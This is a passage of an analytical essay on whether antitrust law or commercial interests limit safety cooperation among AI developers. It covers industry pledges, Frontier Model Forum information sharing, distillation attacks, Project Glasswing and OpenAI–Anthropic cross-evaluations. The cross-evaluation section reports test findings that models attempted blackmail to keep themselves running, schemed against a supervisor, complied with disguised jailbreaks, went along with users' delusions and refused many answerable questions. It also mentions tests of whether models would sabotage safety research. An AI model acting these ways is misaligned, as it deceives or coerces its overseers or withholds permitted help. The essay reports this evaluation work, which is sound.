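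But the government has to make the decision itself. In *Midcal* (1980), the Court considered a California law that required wine producers to set resale prices and wine merchants to follow them. The state neither chose the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable, so the Court held that the Sherman Act still applied. If California's legislature set a cap on training compute, developers who complied would be in the position of Berkeley's landlords. If it instead ordered them to obey whatever cap their own trade body chose, and the state never reviewed that cap, they would be closer to the wine producers. Congress has more freedom than a state because it can override the Sherman Act with a later statute.

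EU law draws a similar line. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules do not apply to conduct that national law requires of companies, but do apply where the law leaves them room to compete. Another reason the code of practice poses little competition risk is that each signer applies its own risk criteria and reports to a regulator, so it needn't discuss a release with its rivals.

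### Why the pledges stayed cheap

A government host provides no immunity, but it probably makes companies feel safer, since the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute them for publicly signing a document alongside the president. If antitrust fears were holding developers back, they should promise more at these events than elsewhere. Yet apart from the promise at Seoul to halt development under certain conditions, the voluntary pledges contain little that would reduce a frontier developer's revenue by much or its lead at all.

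Perhaps governments didn't ask for more. If nobody proposed a limit, its absence is almost no evidence of whether companies feared lawsuits or lost revenue. The public record mostly supports the view that governments didn't ask. Even when the Biden administration used its legal powers over large training runs, in an executive order of October 2023, it required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations but didn't limit their size. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

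Governments asked for still less in 2026, and the views American officials expressed made them unlikely to propose a compute cap. At a summit in India that February, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration, which 86 countries signed, contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

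What governments ask for depends partly on what they expect companies to accept. *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (Prokerala, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, describing the Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". The participating companies included Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, and Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips under a compute cap. Any text that both could sign was always going to be modest. The fact that governments didn't ask for more therefore doesn't fully clear the companies, since some of them may have made it plain that asking was pointless.

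In one case the government considered asking developers for more than it eventually did. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting them to give the government early access to their most advanced models, so that it can vet the models for national security risks before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version allowed 90 days for this voluntary review and the final one 30. It quoted Politico, which called the change "the AI industry's latest victory in its push to avert heavier federal oversight".

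This case comes close to separating antitrust concerns from commercial motives. Each developer would submit its own model to the government, without any agreement with rivals, so antitrust law gave it little reason to object to a longer review. But a finished model loses sales if it waits three months instead of one. If developers pushed for the shorter period, they were probably protecting their revenue or their lead. Still, the change may have had as much to do with Trump's own views. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. "The AI industry" is also a broad label, and the developers that later endorsed a slower pace may not have been the ones lobbying in May.

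The EU code is harder to interpret. The Commission asked for outside evaluations, fast incident reports and a promise to hold back models that fail a company's own risk criteria. These commitments carry some commercial cost and little antitrust risk. Most frontier developers signed, as the antitrust explanation predicts. But they had to obey the underlying Act anyway, and signing gave them a simpler way to show compliance, so it is weak evidence that they would accept commercial costs for safety. Meta and xAI objected to overreach, legal uncertainty and harm to innovation, and neither cited competition law. That fits the cost explanation somewhat better, though xAI accepted the safety chapter and objected to the rest.

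Defenders of the antitrust explanation have a good argument that government hosting would not protect a joint pause. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, a pause signed at the White House would still be an output restriction, and customers could still sue over it. Hosting therefore gives the least protection to the promises with the most antitrust risk. On this view, the companies signed only what was legally safe, and their lawyers would have given the same advice whoever was hosting.

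Antitrust law can't explain why the promises that the Accord's signers did make are so loose. The Accord sets no deadline for completing an outside audit and doesn't require companies to publish a summary of the auditor's findings, though neither term would restrict output. It also includes no fines for skipping a test. Penalties that rivals impose on each other, such as shutting an offender out of a shared service, might create antitrust problems, but a fine that each company separately promised to pay the government would not.

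## Information shared through the Frontier Model Forum and similar groups

AI developers also cooperate without a government host, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any smaller developer is a member. What these six companies share and withhold is some evidence of whether legal advice or commercial interests limit their cooperation.

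The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) under American tax law, a category that includes trade associations. According to its *Our mission*, member fees fund it and members' representatives sit on its board. It has a policy against lobbying. It asks members to support it financially for at least three years and to show that their safety reviews can lead them to delay or suspend a model. Every member has therefore accepted that it may have to delay a model, but each decides alone when to do so.

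Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is research. It runs workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, model security, and the safety frameworks that companies publish. Its technical reports cover subjects such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and when to bring in outside assessors. In October 2023, the founding companies and several philanthropists set up the Forum's AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That is a small sum for companies of this size, and neither the grants nor the reports limit what anyone sells.

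### The 2025 information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share some information that they would not publish. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They practised on already public material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies.

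The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure. They include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

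Suppose Microsoft finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Microsoft can send the prompt to the other five members through the Forum's private channel. Google can then test its own model with the prompt and train it to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including evaluations, threat detection and safety research. All nine concern safety or security, so Google could not use what it learned to make its chatbot more attractive to customers.

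None of the three categories covers prices, customers, training plans or release dates. Information about capabilities of concern is the closest to a commercial secret, because a company that warns rivals about a dangerous new capability may also reveal that it has a new model. The Forum does not say in its public updates whether members give such warnings before release.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but it does not appear to have published any antitrust rules for its meetings. Trade associations commonly circulate an agenda in advance, have a lawyer attend, and forbid members to discuss prices, customers or future output. The Forum may well do the same, but outsiders can't check whether its rules forbid members to mention a launch date, or whether anyone enforces them.

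In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the same channel to develop guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which have both innocent and dangerous purposes. The Forum gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange reports every day or only a few times a year.

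Both explanations predict this kind of sharing, since it is legally safe and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The slow start fits the antitrust explanation a little better. The Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing from its first day, yet its members took 20 months to sign an agreement. Some of that time presumably went on protecting trade secrets, so antitrust concerns do not explain the whole delay.

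### Distillation by Chinese competitors

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer.

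American companies can spot a distillation campaign more easily together than alone. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies reported that these developers spread their requests over many providers and routes to avoid detection at any single point. American companies could compare the networks that suspicious accounts use, the behavior of those accounts, and hashed prompts, which are codes that show whether two companies received the same question without revealing it.

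Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation.

Developers have an obvious commercial motive to stop distillation. Meserole has testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped to cut that lead to between 4 and 6 months. A developer that stops the copying keeps its advantage for longer and can charge more. Stopping it also benefits security, because a distilled model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and alter. Customers who want a cheap model would lose out, at least in the short run.

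#### Whether antitrust law limited the sharing

In testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said that the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". According to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share and would cooperate more if regulators made the rules clearer. In his written testimony, Meserole also asked for guidance on export controls, so antitrust may not be the only law that worries the companies' lawyers.

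They were strikingly cautious about detection, even though the 2025 agreement already covers attempts to get into a model without permission. Fraudulent accounts seem to fit that description.

#### How risky the sharing is

One can reasonably argue that the legal risk is high. The participants are close competitors and have signed an agreement, so a plaintiff would not need to infer one. Using the Forum as a go-between does not remove the risk. In a February 2026 filing described in Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department argued that competitors may be acting together when they share information and expect the same in return, whether or not a third party handles it. That lawsuit was against producers of frozen potatoes, who allegedly exchanged sensitive information through a benchmarking service. The AI developers are also sharing information to hold back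 other competitors, whose low prices benefit customers.

But sharing signs of distillation probably carries little antitrust risk. The information is about people who break a company's terms of service, and reveals very little about prices or future products. Each company can still decide for itself whether to close an account. The Supreme Court approved a similar exchange in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Builders had been reserving cement for the same job from several producers at a guaranteed price, then taking more than the job needed when the market price rose. The producers shared details of these contracts to catch builders doing this. Later decisions have read the case narrowly, but sharing information about fake accounts is close to its facts.

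The government also wants the companies to cooperate. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help the private sector coordinate against distillation, and the security agencies treat distillation as a threat to the country in their advisory. A lawsuit by the federal government over the sharing would therefore be surprising. A Chinese developer could try to sue, but it would have to explain in an American court how it obtained its accounts.

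Sharing information still carries some antitrust risk. According to Just Security, the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats does not cover distillation. State attorneys general can also sue, and *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reported that, in comments to the federal agencies, they opposed a bright-line safe harbour for information sharing. Still, Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver (here, any official protection for safety talks) suggests. Just Security's article is more pessimistic about the law, but the people who wrote it helped develop a bill that would change that law.

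Agreeing on countermeasures would be much riskier. If the three companies agreed to refuse the same customers, a court might call it a boycott. They could also agree to hide more of their models' reasoning, which makes a model harder to copy but less useful to honest customers. Or they could all restrict new models to trusted customers for the first few months. A company that did this alone wouldn't be fully protected, because a Chinese developer could distil a rival's comparable model instead. A joint restriction would work better, but it would look like an output restriction, and the Just Security article conceded that it might be illegal per se.

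#### What the episode says about the two explanations

The sharing of information about distillation probably does little to show which explanation is right. Rivals make money by cooperating in this way, but detecting distillation together probably carries little antitrust risk, so they would be about equally likely to do it under either explanation.

The companies' silence about countermeasures is better evidence, and it favours the antitrust explanation. Joint countermeasures would probably be profitable but legally risky. Companies that worried only about revenue should at least have discussed them, but Meserole says these companies did not. If this silence had a probability of 0.6 under the antitrust explanation and 0.3 under the commercial cost explanation, someone who started with even odds should give the antitrust explanation a probability of 67 percent.

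There are reasons for a lower estimate. Each company's defences are trade secrets, and a developer with good ones may be happy for distillers to move on to a rival. Meserole's members would benefit from clearer rules, which gives him some reason to emphasise the problem, although he was speaking to Congress and not to a reporter. Caution about discussing distillation is also weak evidence about a joint pause, since the same company might avoid discussing distillation because its lawyers object and avoid discussing a pause because it wants to keep selling models.

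### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not willing to sell to everyone. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

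Participants were to use the model defensively, to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Partners would share findings and best practices with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

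The partners' contracts initially included confidentiality terms. Anthropic said the partners had asked for them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May Anthropic loosened the policy. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners who followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure could now tell outside security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and journalists about flaws.

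#### The objection

Madhavi Singh, who wrote the ProMarket warning about Glasswing, thinks the arrangement clearly counts as concerted action and could be a concerted refusal to deal. Google can use Mythos to repair its browser, but makers of competing browsers may have no access. If Anthropic later releases the model to everyone, attackers will be able to use it too, and Google's rivals will be easier targets. CrowdStrike likewise gained an advantage over smaller security firms.

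Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had chosen the participants, which did not include OpenAI, Meta or Oracle. Some critics suspected that the secrecy was partly marketing. Singh recalled that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but the large-scale harms it feared did not appear after the release.

#### The reply

The security argument for limited access is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that can find a hidden flaw in an operating system can help defenders repair it or attackers exploit it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start at once, while defenders still have to verify each flaw, write a patch and persuade people to install it.

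The roughly 50 initial partners seem to have used their head start. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the head start would be short. A wider release would also have made Mythos easier to distil.

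Anthropic also has a good legal answer. A single supplier can usually choose its customers, and Anthropic appears to have picked the participants itself. Singh's refusal-to-deal claim needs more, such as evidence that the partners agreed to keep others out. The closest public evidence of such an agreement is the confidentiality terms, which the partners asked for and which may have kept useful warnings inside the group. But the original terms lasted only about a month.

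The programme also grew in a way that would be odd for a cartel. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly four times the original number. In October it announced that members would move into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which qualified security professionals can apply. Companies outside Glasswing also had an alternative, since OpenAI had started its own programme for trusted security teams in February.

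The selection criteria are harder to defend. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to prevent the most damage with a limited number of places, but it favours companies that are already large. A browser with two million users would not qualify, even if each user was in as much danger as a Chrome user.

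Singh suggested that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department quickly answered requests from medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Just Security warns that these reviews often take months, and a model like Mythos may have competitors by then.

Glasswing is therefore weak evidence about what holds developers back. If Anthropic alone chose the partners, the partners took little legal risk. If Singh is right, companies with very large legal departments took a serious risk and let Anthropic announce it, which counts against the antitrust explanation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also belong to the Forum, where lawyers were apparently nervous about a conversation on distillation. Those lawyers probably considered Glasswing safer than that conversation.

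### What rivals do not tell each other

The table compares the information developers share with what they apparently do not. The ratings are judgements, and some could be wrong because developers may exchange information privately.

| Information | Do rivals share it? | Legal risk | Value of secrecy | What best explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and other flaws | Yes | Low | Low | No gap |
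| Signs of distillation | Yes, cautiously | Low | Low | Legal caution |
| Countermeasures to distillation | No, according to Meserole | Medium to high | Medium | Law, and some secrecy |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Permitted if dangerous, but no public example | Medium | High | Secrecy |
| Training plans | No public sign of it | Medium | Very high | Secrecy |
| Release dates | No public sign of it | High | Medium | Law, at least in part |

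Antitrust law rarely discourages a company from publishing information by itself. If a company keeps information from everyone, it probably has a reason other than antitrust for not sharing it with competitors.

Frontier developers closely guard their training plans, which include the data and methods they intend to use and the size and timing of their next training run. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. A rival that knew these details could avoid expensive mistakes and copy what worked. Developers seem very unlikely to exchange this information freely, even if Congress exempted all their conversations with each other from antitrust law.

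Commercial secrecy also best explains why developers stay silent about unreleased capabilities. Anthropic could lawfully have announced Mythos as soon as the model existed, but according to Singh, the public first learned of it through an accidental leak. Safety may be another reason to keep quiet, since news of a dangerous ability can encourage others to build it. The Forum's agreement lets members warn each other about such abilities, so their lawyers evidently thought at least some warnings were legal. If members rarely give these warnings before a release, they are probably protecting their lead over competitors.

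SpaceXAI's absence from the Forum is also hard to blame on antitrust law. Joining would expose it to much the same legal risk that six of its competitors have accepted. The Frontier Model Forum says it is working to include other frontier developers in its information sharing, and admitting more competitors makes a group less vulnerable to claims that it excludes them.

Release dates are different because developers could benefit from exchanging them privately even when they would not benefit from publishing them. A developer that announces its schedule helps its rivals and gets nothing back, but two developers that swap schedules can avoid launching in the same week and worry less about being overtaken. Those same benefits would make the exchange legally dangerous, so the law is a good explanation for the lack of any public sign of it. Legal caution may reduce safety here, since two companies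 could each cut testing short to beat a launch that the other has not planned.

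## Testing of one company's models by another

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and in late August both published the results. Such testing requires closer contact than warning a competitor about a jailbreak, because the tester spends weeks looking for weaknesses in the competitor's models. The two companies had no antitrust exemption, and no regulator or customer seems to have objected.

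Each company tested only models that the other already sold. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and left out o3-pro for technical reasons, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers used APIs, which paying customers use to send requests to a model on its owner's servers, so neither company had to hand over its model weights. The testers had little access that an ordinary customer could not buy, but OpenAI (2025) reported that both companies had relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would prevent researchers from finding out how the model itself answers them.

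### What the tests found

OpenAI ran four families of tests on the Claude models and compared the results with those of its own models:

- Instruction hierarchy tests check whether a model puts its operator's instructions ahead of a user's attempts to override them. In one, researchers gave the model a secret password and tried to trick it into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.
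- Jailbreak tests included 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models resisted most of them but scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Their main weakness was the past tense. When a question about how to promote racism asked which tactics had worked in the past, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered it, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.
- Hallucination tests measure how often a model invents facts, in this case without access to the web. The Claude models rarely invented anything, but they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers and also made more things up.
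- Scheming tests look for deception. OpenAI ran each of 13 simulated tasks 100 times. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, and then found that using it would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

Anthropic concentrated on misuse and on harmful things a model might do by itself. An automated investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, each with about 100 turns of conversation, and researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand. According to Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

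Anthropic's researchers reported results unfavorable to their own models as well as to OpenAI's. They judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures, though o3 refused inappropriately in about 4 percent of some extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to go along with a simulated user's delusions. Every model from both companies sometimes attempted blackmail to keep itself running when the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong enough reason.

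### What the companies disputed and changed

Both companies criticized their own methods more than they criticized each other. OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent jailbreaks and concluded that their automatic grader had wrongly failed a number of acceptable Claude answers. They thought these errors accounted for most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also said they had designed almost all the scheming tests to catch OpenAI's smaller models, so comparisons with Claude were unreliable.

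Anthropic acknowledged that most of its tests used a format that OpenAI does not recommend, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. It also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, so any bias in Claude could have affected the findings.

In its own report, OpenAI didn't contest the finding on misuse. It replied that GPT-5, launched in early August, was significantly better in this respect and had also reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as broadly in line with research it was already doing, and GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so the tests probably confirmed OpenAI's plans more than they changed them. Anthropic does not appear to have attributed any particular change in Claude to OpenAI's tests.

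The timing also made the criticism less damaging to both companies. By the time the reports appeared, GPT-5 had become OpenAI's main model and Anthropic had replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.1. Customers concerned that GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack could use a newer model.

The companies remained wary of each other throughout. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same August because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that the dispute involved a different team and had nothing to do with the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher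 at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped that such tests would become more regular.

### The second agreement

There is no public record that the two companies have repeated the exercise or that a third developer has joined them. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to agreeing on another round of testing. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to a news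 summary quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

Antitrust does not explain the collapse well. The proposed terms were much like those of 2025, the relevant law had not changed in between, and nobody had sued over the first exercise. Lawyers may still have been more cautious about a binding contract than about a pilot that researchers ran among themselves. They might also have objected for reasons other than antitrust.

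One such ground is ordinary liability for harm. If OpenAI warned Anthropic in writing that a model would help build a weapon, and Anthropic sold it anyway, a victim's lawyers could use the warning to show that Anthropic knew of the danger. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, regards this as an advantage of cross-lab evaluation, because a company that ignored such a warning would face "enormous" liability. Ehsan concludes instead that a company that avoids testing also avoids the written record. Fear of liability could stop rivals from agreeing to test each other's models, and an antitrust exemption would not reduce that fear.

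The risk of copying is another possible obstacle. A rival that can question a model at length can also collect its answers for distillation. The promise not to keep data suggests that both companies had thought about this, but such a promise is hard to check, and Anthropic had already accused OpenAI of misusing its access.

The companies have not explained their decision, so it is only weak evidence about whether antitrust or cost was the reason. If the collapse had a probability of 0.3 under the antitrust explanation and 0.4 under the cost explanation, someone who began with even odds would end up only 57 percent confident in the cost explanation.

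At a conference in September 2026, Musk went much further, suggesting that SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers let competitors test their models before release instead of assessing their own. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reported that he thought companies could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. But no developer is publicly known to have given a competitor an unreleased model on these terms.

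### Outside testers as a hub

Developers do give unreleased models to outsiders who don't compete with them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced both agreements together, but each company dealt only with the institute. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests both companies' models.

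These testers can see much more than a rival company did in 2025. The British AI Security Institute said that the companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CyberScoop reported that by September 2025 the American and British researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and methods of attack.

The British institute has also compared the two companies' models directly. It tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Claude would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. Anthropic had not yet released one of the Claude models. The companies had not tested each other's unreleased models, and the institute could do so without either company giving the other access. However, the institute could read the full written reasoning of the Claude models but not that of GPT-5.

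Private evaluators play a similar role. METR, the nonprofit that counted the safety frameworks, tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with such evaluators in 2026. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

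In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and can watch how it operates. They might learn things that testing a finished model would not show, such as whether managers had ignored concerns raised by staff or the company had cut a test short to meet a deadline. But *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) argues in its title that access does not guarantee useful findings. Evaluators still need to know what to look for and be free to report it. The audits requested in the White House Accord have a similar weakness, since the auditors report to the company's board.

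#### How the hub keeps rivals apart

Antitrust lawyers describe this kind of arrangement as a wheel, with the tester as the hub and its separate contracts with developers as the spokes. An agreement among the developers themselves would be the rim, which Section 1 treats most severely.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each send a new model to the same institute in March. The institute finds that both models can be persuaded to help with a cyberattack. It tells each company only about its own model, and each decides for itself whether to fix the flaw, delay the launch or go ahead. After both launches, the institute publishes a general description of the attack so that other developers can defend against it. The public benefits from a comparison of the two models, but neither company learns in advance what its rival will sell or when.

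Some benefits of testing by a rival are harder to replace. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered situations its own researchers had not focused on, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. A developer can get part of this benefit by running a rival's published tests on its own unreleased models. Anthropic released its materials for this kind of use, and publishing them requires no agreement with anyone.

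#### When a hub could carry an unlawful agreement

Competitors who never speak to each other can still conspire through a third party. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas that showed their films later. Each letter named all eight distributors as recipients, so each knew that its competitors had received the same demand. Although there was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it among themselves, the Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy because each had gone along with a plan that it knew depended on the others.

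In a more recent case, the middleman made the connection explicit. Toys "R" Us wanted toy manufacturers to stop selling their most popular products to discount warehouse clubs. The manufacturers were reluctant to lose these sales to one another, so the retailer relayed assurances to each that the others would hold back too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had an agreement with one another, not just separate deals with the retailer.

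An AI tester could create a rim in the same way. If it told OpenAI that Anthropic would hold back its next model provided OpenAI did the same, and then carried back OpenAI's acceptance, the companies would have agreed to restrict output without meeting. Companies come close to such an agreement if they each promise a common auditor that they will stop when any one company's model fails, even if the auditor never passes messages between them.

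A tester can also reveal secrets by accident. If it tells OpenAI that it can't start work until April because it is busy with a competitor's model, OpenAI learns roughly when the competitor plans to launch. Separate teams and reports for each client would reduce this danger, as would a rule against discussing one client's timetable with another.

The rules also matter more when competitors run the hub themselves. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing how to set up an industry standards body. Such a body would probably raise few antitrust concerns if it only designed tests and published methods. But if its members let it decide which models could go on sale, a court might treat its decisions as an agreement among them, and a smaller developer that failed the test would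 have a reason to sue.

### Why rivals tested only released models

Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic "potentially" tested only released models because they feared that working together on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. He argues that access to unreleased models and private safety research may face greater antitrust uncertainty, which could deter companies from sharing them.

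It is reasonable to worry that testing another company's model could lead to an antitrust suit. If Anthropic tested an unreleased OpenAI model in May and then postponed its own launch from June to September, a plaintiff could allege that the companies had used the test to agree on timing. Even if the allegation were false, Anthropic might have to hand over months of internal messages to disprove it.

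But the companies could reduce this risk considerably. Businesses that plan to merge often use "clean teams", small groups who may see the other side's secrets but may not share them with colleagues who set prices or plan products. A developer could let a few safety researchers test a rival's model on the same terms, without telling them the launch date. Felstead himself thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify under an existing statute that stops courts from treating joint research as automatically illegal. Antitrust law might therefore make such testing slower and more expensive to arrange, but probably would not rule it out.

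Neither company appears to have publicly explained the limit, on antitrust grounds or any other. OpenAI said only that the exercise was meant to explore what models tend to do, not to estimate the likelihood of real-world harm. Released models were good enough for that purpose. The companies' silence is weak evidence that antitrust played no part, since legal advice usually stays private.

There are several other possible reasons. Testing takes up researchers' time, which is especially scarce just before a launch. An unreleased model may have dangerous abilities that its developer doesn't yet know how to contain, so every additional user is a security risk. Bad results could embarrass a company just as it is trying to win customers. Most importantly, the tests would show a competitor what the new model can do and where it fails, early enough for the competitor to adjust its own plans.

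The agreements with government institutes help narrow down these explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic found the staff and accepted the security risk when the institutes wanted unreleased models, so neither obstacle can have been decisive. OpenAI also found the 2025 tests fairly straightforward to run. Embarrassment is a better explanation, but the companies could have agreed to keep results private until after the launch. The remaining explanations are that a rival can profit from what it learns and that deals between rivals draw more suspicion under antitrust law.

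Commercial secrecy seems the stronger of the two, because developers guard information even from outsiders who sell no competing model. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. A contract between one developer and an independent evaluator carries very little antitrust risk. A company that guards its information this closely from an evaluator would presumably guard it even more closely from its closest competitor, whatever the antitrust rules were.

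The 2025 exercise disproves the strongest version of the antitrust explanation, that companies are too afraid of the law to make any direct safety agreement with a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic made one, announced it and published the faults they found in each other's models. But the agreement required very little of them. They relaxed some safeguards for each other's researchers and accepted some bad publicity about models they were already replacing. Both explanations predict that companies will cooperate on such terms, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether they would accept a demanding agreement if the law allowed it.

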